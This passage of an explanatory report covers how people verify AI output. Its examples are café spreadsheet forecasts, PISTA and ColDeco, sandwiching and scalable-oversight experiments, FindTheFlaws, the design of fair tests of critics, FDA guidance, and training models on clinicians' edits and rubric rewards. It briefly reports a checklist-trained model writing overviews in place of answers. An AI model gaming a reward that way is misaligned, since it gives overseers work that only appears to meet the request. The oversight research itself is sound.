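The changed-input check missed all four errors because closing cash fell in every version. It is better at finding an input that nothing uses, or a plus sign that should be a minus. One MBABench-2.0 agent recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in, so raising that tax would have increased the company's cash. The check becomes much stronger if the owner also predicts how much cash will change. Over 90 days, an extra £10 a day should reduce her cash by £900. It falls by only £590 when March's wages are missing, and by £912.50 when the agent spread wages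 evenly.

Rebuilding the model independently catches the most errors but takes the longest. Grossman needed half a day to build the most complex of the five models, whereas Claude took minutes. A non-expert could therefore ask an AI from a different company to rebuild the model from the original notes, then investigate any difference. A match is less informative than a difference, because AI agents can misread instructions in the same way. In one MBABench-2.0 task, seven agents all reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for the movement, which was 26.4 million.

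None of the checks in the table finds the forgotten tax bill, because it is missing from both the sheet and the notes. Finding it requires someone who knows what a café has to pay.

### Tools for opening up a formula

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) defines a co-audit tool as any tool that helps a person check what an AI has produced. The paper, written at Microsoft, uses spreadsheets as its main example. It describes three possible outcomes of a check: the person accepts the result, finds a mistake in it, or realises that the request itself was wrong. A good tool should also help people notice mistakes in their requests. For example, a list of the café's costs might remind its owner that the request left out tax.

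One such tool, ColDeco, splits an AI-written formula into intermediate columns. Suppose the café's supplier gives 10% off orders of 100 kg or more, and the agent calculates each order's cost with this formula, where B2 is the weight and C2 the price per kilogram:

`=B2*C2*(1-IF(B2>100,0.1,0))`

The owner may not be able to read the formula, which is invented for this example. If a separate column shows the discount for each order, she sees 10% beside 140 kg, 0% beside 60 kg and 0% beside 100 kg. The last discount is wrong because the formula tests for more than 100 kg, so it leaves out orders of exactly 100 kg. According to *TableTalk* (2025), ColDeco also explains functions in plain language and highlights representative rows, so a person doesn't have to search hundreds of orders for the unusual case.

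Splitting a formula this way shows what it does, but the owner still has to know what it should do. If she doesn't remember the supplier's terms, 0% beside 100 kg looks fine. She also has to look at the parts. *TableTalk* describes an AI agent that builds spreadsheets in stages with its user, and compares it with a simpler tool. Participants did little testing with either, and evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets from both.

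### Taking part while the agent works

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent released in April 2026 and designed to get people to check its work before it finishes. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the minor operations behind each change into one step, then shows what it did and why, the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison.

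The researchers tested PISTA with 12 graduate students and 4 financial analysts. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and summarised them. People found 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, or about 34 against 28 in total. These counts include some issues that the tool itself pointed out. The paper reports no significance test for the difference. The finished spreadsheets met about half of the tasks' requirements either way (0.53 with PISTA and 0.50 without).

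PISTA's users explained in more detail what the agent had done, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They also trusted the agent more, which is risky when half of the requirements remain unmet. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Only six people used the feature that displays formulas and the cells they refer to.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in an agent's decisions, and that better ways of reviewing finished work won't be enough. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because people who reviewed the finished work had only a summary. The study therefore can't separate the effect of pausing from the effect of seeing explanations and formulas. A fairer comparison would have given these reviewers the same information at the end. With 16 people, a modest improvement in the finished spreadsheets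 would also have been hard to detect.

Involving people early still makes sense. If an agent misreads how often a company pays its staff, every later figure for cash and profit is wrong, but a person can correct the misreading at the start with one sentence. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this at Microsoft, using an Excel agent that asked questions and proposed a plan before editing the spreadsheet. The 24 participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 of them changed anything in the first plan they saw. They needed fewer rounds of changes afterwards and preferred planning, although it took slightly longer. Their finished workbooks had much the same contents as those they made without a plan. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget, and the researchers didn't score the results for correctness.

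Taking part also has drawbacks that won't show up in a 15-minute task. A large model could need dozens of approvals, and people may start clicking through them, as doctors do with frequent warnings. Someone who has approved every step may also find it harder to question the whole model. In the earlier experiment on fact-checking in small steps, people who saw an AI's steps resisted its wrong advice less often than people who saw only its verdict.

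It would make sense for the café owner to take part where her own knowledge matters, by confirming the dates, the units and how she pays her staff. She could then run the five checks on the finished forecast, because an error may arise only when separate steps combine. Nobody has yet tested whether doing both works better than either alone.

### Review in banks and businesses

None of these studies covered a bank, an auditor or an investor reviewing an AI-built model at work. Failures of human-built spreadsheets suggest that large institutions don't reliably catch simple errors. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 publicly reported failures since 1995 and traced 71 to ordinary mistakes in formulas, typing or moving data. In January 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a single wrong date had cost it about $92 million. In 2012, a JPMorgan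 risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the bank's trades look safer than they were. The bank's inquiry found that staff had approved the model under pressure and that it relied on manual copying and pasting.

These cases show that a professional's approval doesn't prove anyone recalculated the figures. They can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds, because errors that reviewers catch rarely reach the news.

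The closest evidence on AI-produced analysis comes from people who use it in business. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analysis of a television maker's sales. They saw a written account of the AI's methods and results, but not the code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay.

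They still missed many serious flaws, and no flaw was obvious to everyone. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed, although spotting this takes no technical knowledge. When Virk and Liu set out the AI's work as separate steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. With groups this small, we can't be sure that the layout made the difference. The AI was also a 2024 model, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

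Participants were better at noticing the AI's mistakes than its omissions. Most didn't object when it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, even though people in marketing certainly know about holidays. It may therefore be more useful to ask a reviewer what is missing from an analysis than whether it looks right. An accountant who has never seen the café's spreadsheet could answer that question in a few minutes, and would probably name the tax bill first.

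## How would you test a verification aid before relying on it?

A non-expert can't tell from her own experience whether a verification aid works. When she accepts an answer after using one, she doesn't find out whether the answer was right or the aid missed a mistake. To test the aid, somebody who knows the right answers has to check her decisions.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such aids, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI using the aid, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then judge the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts.

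The non-experts in such tests are in the same position as anyone using an AI that knew more than any expert, except that experts can catch the failures before they do any harm. If an aid keeps passing, that is some reason to trust it where no expert can check the results, although a more capable AI might make different kinds of mistakes.

### The first sandwiching experiment

At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test, which they reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The aid was a conversation with the AI, which people could question however they liked. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

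| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI did about ten points better than the AI's best result, and 18 to 28 points better than people alone. But these results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%). This fit the design, since those two knew or could do more than the AI, but it also removed the people the AI was least likely to help.

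The researchers also made the task easier than real checking by telling participants the right answer after each question, so people could learn when to trust the AI. A patient using a chatbot gets no such feedback. The researchers also used existing answer keys instead of the experts.

On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the AI to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the researchers combined the four people's votes, the answers with the highest possible confidence (99%) were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

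### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person using an AI can score higher than either would alone, even if she checks nothing the AI writes. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 55% alone. The AI is right on 60% of the questions she knows and 60% of those she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the AI on the others, she scores 76%, which is very close to what people scored in the exam experiment.

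Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that this strategy explains part of the gain. They re-examined records of 399 attempts at exam questions and found that people sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People did best on questions where they sent no messages. The longer conversations may not have caused the wrong answers, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard. But if careful questioning had been the main source of the gain, the longer conversations should have had better results.

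The story questions showed no such pattern. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy can't explain that half of the result. People in that group often did check the AI's answers, by asking it for a quotation and then looking for the quotation in the story.

The strategy stops helping as AI systems improve. If the AI in the example were right on 98% of the questions, she would score 98.8% by answering what she knew and copying the rest. She would still accept all of the AI's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer. If the AI also correctly answered every question she could, her score would be no higher than the AI's.

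### New experiments on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see whether people could check answers without relying on prior knowledge. They wrote or adapted two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The AI answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so anyone who copied it would have scored 75%. People who chatted freely with the AI scored 69%. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the AI's score alone.

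The paper's longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), lets readers separate the questions by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The overall figures imply that people chose correctly about 82% of the time when the AI was right.

Not all of the 72 successes came from people catching the AI's errors by questioning it. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about one in five of the AI's errors, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. People who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the AI got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

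For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave them far more time. Each person worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told everyone that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

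After up to 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group beat GPT-4. It got 75% of the questions right, compared with 73% for people with the list and 74% for people without it. One reason the list didn't help is that many of its suggested questions weren't useful. Experts looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

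People became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One person who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

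Some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a search would expose 80% of its errors, a search that finds no error should raise confidence to about 94% (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2)). If the search would expose only 20% of errors, confidence should rise to about 79%. A non-expert researching the law of evidence has little idea which case applies. A test of a verification aid should therefore record people's confidence and compare it with how often they are right.

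The two experiments used models from 2023 and simple aids, and Recchia and colleagues stress that the results aren't evidence against more elaborate methods. But they say they know of no public test with human judges in which such a method did better than showing people a leading AI's preferred answer and its supporting argument. Most debate experiments compared debate with a baseline that is easier to beat, a consultant that argues for a wrong answer half the time.

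### Did the checker find the real error?

A checker can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose the junior doctor rejects a dose of 5 mg of apixaban because she wrongly remembers that the patient is allergic to it. An experiment that recorded only whether she accepted or rejected the answer would score her as correct. But she hasn't noticed that the dose is too high, and she might prescribe the wrong drug next.

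To find out what checkers have noticed, researchers need answers in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such collections, with about 2,650 items in total:

- **Medicine:** AI answers to exam questions that AI models tended to get wrong, with experts' descriptions of the errors.
- **Science:** correct step-by-step solutions to graduate-level questions, and flawed ones written by experts.
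- **Mathematics:** correct and flawed solutions written by AI.
- **Coding:** arguments for and against proposed programs, with experts' explanations of what is wrong with the arguments.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** AI answers in which experts judged every sentence.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI models from 2024 and 2025 could recognise a flawed solution and name the flaw. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed science solutions but worse at identifying the flaws. In the medical collection, the best model named the error in 80% of the flawed answers. One clinician doing the same task named it in 34%, though a single person is a weak standard for comparison.

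The hardest arguments were those that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, such as correctly concluding that a program doesn't work but blaming the wrong line. The best model identified what was wrong in 40% of these cases, and the experts' descriptions matched the reference explanation in only 26%. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in deciding what counts as the error.

With data like this, researchers can test whether a critic or a debate leads people to the real mistake. Where experts have marked every sentence, they can also count false alarms. But the collections don't resemble everyday use. In the medical one, 160 of the 222 reliably labelled answers are flawed, so a realistic test with 5% wrong answers could use all 62 correct answers but only three flawed ones. Many errors in the other collections are deliberate, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the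 ones AI systems make in normal use.

### Designing a fair test

Suppose a hospital wants to test a critic that flags doubtful AI answers to doctors' questions about drugs. It could randomly assign doctors to check the same answers with or without the critic, then compare the two groups' results with each other and with what would happen if nobody checked.

| Comparison | What the hospital would learn |
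|---|---|
| Doctors who see the AI's answers but no flags | Whether the critic adds anything |
| The AI alone, with every answer accepted | Whether checking improves on copying the AI |
| The critic alone, with every flagged answer rejected | Whether the doctor's judgement adds anything |
| Doctors who have no AI | Whether the AI and critic together are better than ordinary practice |

Many of the studies in earlier sections lacked at least one of these. Recchia and colleagues included only ten people without AI in their main experiment, too few for a firm comparison.

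The hospital should use both planted errors and natural ones, which the AI made by itself. It knows where the planted errors are, so it can count how many the doctors miss, but planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones. Natural errors are more realistic, but experts have to find them first and will overlook some. Planted errors can help estimate how many natural errors the experts overlook. If experts who don't know about the planting find 45 of 50 planted errors and 18 natural ones, there are probably about 20 natural errors, provided that both kinds are equally hard to find.

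The experts should also mark the doctors' decisions without knowing who had the critic. They need to agree on the right answers, because ambiguous questions are common. Of the 319 items in the medical collection of *FindTheFlaws*, 97 didn't meet the standard for reliable use.

The share of wrong answers should be close to what doctors will meet in practice, since rarer errors may be harder to catch. But if only 5% of answers are wrong, each group has to check 1,000 answers to encounter 50 errors, which takes 50 hours at three minutes per answer. Even then, if a group catches 60% of the errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A faster plan is to run most of the test with a higher share of errors, and have a smaller group work at the realistic rate to see whether they miss a larger share of them.

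The hospital should report results separately for right and wrong AI answers, because a combined score can hide poor performance on the wrong ones. In Recchia's preliminary experiment, people scored 71% overall but did worse than chance when the AI was wrong. The hospital should also record how long checking takes and repeat the test over several sessions. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, the aid that had helped most made no significant difference once people had more practice. Other aids could become more useful with practice, or people might start to ignore them.

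### A worked example with false alarms

Suppose doctors check 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. If they catch 16% of the errors unaided, roughly the rate among the junior clinicians who looked for hallucinations, they find 8 and miss 42. The critic flags 60% of the errors, or 30, and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the 950 correct answers, which is 95 false alarms. The doctors get 125 flags, 24% of which mark actual errors.

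Whether this is an improvement depends on what the doctors do with the flags. If they reject every flagged answer, they remove 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones. If they investigate each flag and judge it correctly 80% of the time, they reject 24 wrong answers and 19 right ones, leaving 26 errors. At ten minutes a flag, this takes about 21 hours and catches 16 more errors than the doctors would have caught unaided, or one extra error for about every 80 minutes of work. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but few people would spend that long checking a holiday itinerary. The calculation assumes that the doctors catch no errors among the unflagged answers, which is a little pessimistic unless the flags have made them stop reading those answers.

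The same critic would look much better or worse if the test contained a different share of wrong answers:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

A developer who tests the critic on a balanced set, with half of the answers wrong, can truthfully report that 86% of its flags are real. A hospital whose AI is wrong 1% of the time would find that 94% of the same critic's flags are false. Detection and false-alarm rates are therefore more useful to a buyer than the share of flags that are real, because she can combine them with her own AI's error rate. She would still have to repeat the test after a major update to the AI, since the remaining errors might be harder for the critic to detect.

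### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

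To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show how its recommendation applies to the particular patient and point out missing information. For the apixaban question, it could show the label's rule for a lower dose beside the patient's age, weight and latest creatinine result, and display a warning if the creatinine result was missing.

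The FDA also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. In its view, software for time-critical decisions fails the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions.

But the guidance's explanation of the criterion sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. The validation results it recommends describing measure the software's accuracy, not how often doctors notice when the software is wrong. It recommends no test with people beyond noting that developers may in some cases need usability testing to see whether they meet the criterion. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer could follow its recommendations without measuring whether doctors catch wrong advice. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could read the passages behind each answer, and they still gave up most of their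 right answers when wrong advice seemed to have support.

The exemption doesn't cover software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers. Such software counts as a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some lower-risk products. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges in the paper that some users might be unable to identify incorrect outputs and could be harmed by relying on them.

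The paper suggests assessing such devices somewhat like trainee doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The clinical stage would be a natural place to measure how many errors patients and doctors catch. However, National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is only a basis for discussion and sets no requirements. Public comments closed on October 19.

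## How do human checks and corrections train the model?

Correcting an AI's draft note can also affect the notes the model writes afterwards. Suppose the draft lists apixaban 5 mg twice a day, and the doctor changes the dose to 2.5 mg, the figure her patient read off the box. The software keeps the transcript of the visit, the draft and the corrected note. The two notes form a *preference pair*, with the corrected note as the better answer.

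### From one corrected dose to a changed model

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

Loss = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) ÷ π₀(c|x)] − β log [π(d|x) ÷ π₀(d|x)] )

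- **x** is the transcript, **c** the corrected note and **d** the draft.
- **π(c|x)** is the probability that the model in training would write the corrected note, given the transcript. **π₀(c|x)** is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Their ratio shows how much more likely the corrected note has become.
- **β** controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. A higher β keeps it closer, because a smaller shift is enough to bring the loss down.
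- **σ(z)** is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns the difference between the two terms into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the corrected note.
- **−log** turns that probability into a penalty, which is near zero when the probability is near 1.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the corrected note four times as likely as before and the draft half as likely, the predicted probability rises to 0.74 and the loss falls to 0.30. Each training step raises the probability of the corrected note and lowers that of the draft, with a weight proportional to one minus the predicted probability. In this example, that weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.26, so a pair has less influence on training as the model learns to rank it correctly.

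The loss depends only on how much the corrected note's probability has risen relative to the draft's. It can fall even if the corrected note becomes less likely, as long as the draft's probability drops by a larger factor. One pair also doesn't show why 2.5 mg was right. The model might learn to copy doses from the transcript, or just to write "2.5 mg" more often, which would be dangerous for patients who need 5 mg. It needs pairs from many patients to learn to copy the dose instead of favoring one number.

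*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with two other ways to use the same edit. In one, *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer ignores the draft and trains the model to imitate the corrected note. In the other, the developer treats the amount of editing as a penalty and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write drafts that need less of it. Misra and colleagues proved that the best method depends on the users, the data and the model. Combining the methods worked better than any one alone on two writing tasks, although a simulated user made the edits.

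### What training on clinicians' work has achieved

In an early study, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) collected AI-drafted notes that doctors and scribes had corrected in their ordinary work. They trained a model on very little data: 70 notes from seven physicians, divided into 1,279 short passages. Their method raises the probability of words that the editors kept or added and lowers it for words they removed. On a 100-point measure of how well the medical terms matched those in the edited notes, the method scored 62.1, compared with 61.0 for plain imitation. Mixing in older training data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned raised the score to 63.4.

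GPT-4 ranked 500 summaries from each of two collections, while two medical students rated only 25, all from the older collection. For privacy reasons, no person evaluated the summaries based on the edited notes.

DPO did worse than the new method in a test on GPT-2, a very small model. Yao and colleagues suspect that DPO suits small edits poorly because it penalises the whole draft, when most of its words were fine. But the words before the first change cancel out of the loss, so the problem is limited to the unchanged words after it, which don't fully cancel because their probabilities depend on what came before.

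A much larger collection of clinicians' writing also brought only a small gain. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 144,000 complete replies to patients' messages, rather than on edits. Another AI model, which agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time, scored each draft by how closely its content matched an expert's reply, with 1 meaning that it needed no editing. Training raised the average score from 0.10 to 0.14. Clinicians would have had less to delete, because more of each draft was usable (15%, up from 7%), but more to add, because the drafts covered less of what the expert had written (16%, down from 26%). DPO, using pairs that AI agents had constructed, also reached 0.14.

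### Edits of fact, edits of style and missing information

Developers need to know why a clinician changed a draft. A corrected dose should affect the notes of every doctor who uses the system, but one doctor's preference for bullet points probably shouldn't.

Most edits to AI-drafted clinical notes seem to concern facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Clinicians changed details about tests and procedures in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One passage could count in several groups. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians changed terminology, such as "R arm" for "right arm", in only 11.6% of the passages, and language style in 7.2%.

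The line between style edits and clinical edits isn't always clear. Guo and colleagues count a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, but *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) classes changes in certainty as clinical. Treating them as clinical seems safer for training, because a doctor who adds "likely" may be correcting an unjustified diagnosis.

Even a correct factual edit can be a bad training example. Suppose the patient's daughter phones after the visit to report another fall, and the doctor adds it to the note. The note is now more accurate, but that fall isn't in the transcript. A model trained to produce the corrected note from the transcript learns to add falls that nobody mentioned. Jeong and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI note-taking company Abridge, examined edits from 30,000 real patient visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited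 notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support.

Those real edits aren't public, so the researchers created a partly artificial set. They had small models summarise 5,821 hospital stays, then had GPT-5.5 edit the summaries to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

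To fix this, GPT-5.5 compared each edit with the records and undid the unsupported ones before training. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, the untrained model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the untrained model in nine cases, and better in three of them. Ten cases is a small sample, but the automatic measures also generally favoured filtering.

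The filter is better at recognising unsupported facts than personal preferences. For one set of drafts, it agreed with clinicians about whether the records supported the change in 78% of 150 edits. It agreed with experts about whether the change reflected a personal preference in only 13 of 25 edits, which is close to chance.

### How missed errors become good examples

Unedited text creates a more serious bias, because training systems often treat it as approved. In the framework of Misra and colleagues, a draft that the user leaves alone counts as an "empty edit" and gets the best possible score. But the user may have missed an error or not read that part.

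Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians who used an AI note-taker in 2024. Of 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The physicians also assessed 356 drafts and found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3% of them. The study can't show how many of those errors were in unedited notes, but a lack of edits doesn't prove that a note is safe.

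The reviewer's experience also affects what enters the training data. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed them, but the least experienced physician left them in. A model trained on that physician's final note would learn from the invented treatment.

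Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-drafted doses are wrong, and doctors change only wrong doses. The first row uses roughly the junior clinicians' detection rate:

| Detection rate | Wrong doses corrected | Wrong doses treated as approved | Share of approved doses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | 42 | 4.2% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |

If the doctors correct 16% of the wrong doses, the training data contain more than five approvals of a wrong dose for each correction. If they also change 1% of the 950 right doses to wrong ones, they create about ten preference pairs that favour a wrong dose, compared with eight that favour a right one.

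The effect of missed errors depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the 42 missed errors, and a reward for needing few edits gives them the maximum score. DPO is less vulnerable because an unedited draft and its "corrected" version are identical, so the pair neither reinforces nor corrects the errors. But if a developer pairs accepted drafts with rejected ones, the drafts with missed errors become preferred answers.

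Checkers also miss some kinds of error more than others. The doctors in the children's emergency department fixed three times as many unsupported additions as wrong abbreviations, although the drafts contained equal numbers of each. A model trained on their edits would get far fewer examples of how to correct an abbreviation.

Experts can estimate how many errors remain by auditing a random sample of notes. The sample has to include unedited notes, because missed errors accumulate there. If a pharmacist checks 100 doses that doctors left unchanged and finds four wrong, the true error rate for such doses is probably between 1% and 10%. The developer can then give unaudited notes less weight in training or leave out the kinds of text with the most errors. Such audits can be short. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians completed their error survey in a median of 38 seconds, but those physicians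 were assessing drafts from their own visits. An independent expert would also need time to read the record.

The software could also record which passages the doctor checked, for example by noting whether she opened the transcript line behind a dose. Suppose the doctors in the first row checked only 200 of the 1,000 doses, and those 200 included ten of the errors, of which the doctors caught eight. Training only on those 200 would keep all eight corrections, and just two of the 192 approved doses would be wrong, about 1% instead of 4.2%. This works only if the doctors missed errors because they didn't look. Opening the transcript doesn't help someone who can't recognise a wrong dose, so the audit would still be necessary.

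### Rubrics as a reward

Edits require somebody to correct each draft. Experts can instead write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, which an AI grader can use to score thousands of attempts. For the apixaban question, a rubric might give five points for the correct dose, three for using the latest creatinine result and two for explaining the signs of bleeding. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns seven of ten points, or a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

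The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

HealthBench's developers measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro-F1, a score that combines missed and mistaken verdicts, gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and is 1 for perfect agreement. They reported 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 graded answers and obtained 0.707. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. The comparison also covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share,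 so it doesn't show how well the grader applies the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

A rubric score can also create preference pairs for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), an AI model lists the ways an answer to a user's request could fail, based on sample answers of varying quality. This list becomes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each weighted by importance. The model being trained writes two answers, and a larger model scores each answer 25 times on every item to reduce chance variation. A program also checks exact items, such as a word limit. The answer with the higher weighted average is the preferred one. The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on at least one item.

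The researchers made checklists for 130,000 requests and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on one test of following detailed instructions rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. It improved on all five tests, which no other training method they tried did. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

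No expert wrote those checklists, but *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much doctors add. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions from real users, and 111 physicians helped revise them. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2 per question.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench | HealthBench's hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
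| None | 40.6% | 5.2% |
| With AI-drafted rubrics | 46.9% | 21.2% |
| With doctor-revised rubrics | 51.0% | 22.9% |

On the hardest HealthBench questions, the AI's draft rubrics accounted for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. The doctors' revisions mattered more on the full test, where the drafts raised the score by 6.3 points and the revisions added another 4.1. With the revised rubrics, the score on a separate test of medical safety and ethics was slightly lower (81.7%, against 85.3% with the drafts). Automatic graders produced the HealthBench scores, so the gains show that the answers met more written criteria, not that patients would have been better off. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites other research that found a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models.

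The same project shows why it matters who supplies the judgements. Users had chosen between two answers to each question, and physicians who judged the same pairs agreed with them only 60% to 64% of the time. Training on non-experts' preferences would therefore often have favoured the answer that a doctor thought worse. The three physicians who judged each pair all agreed with each other in only 55.2% of cases.

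Adding up points can also hide a serious fault, because several easy criteria can outweigh a critical one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), medical models trained on such totals met more of the criteria after training, but their answers became less appropriate.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

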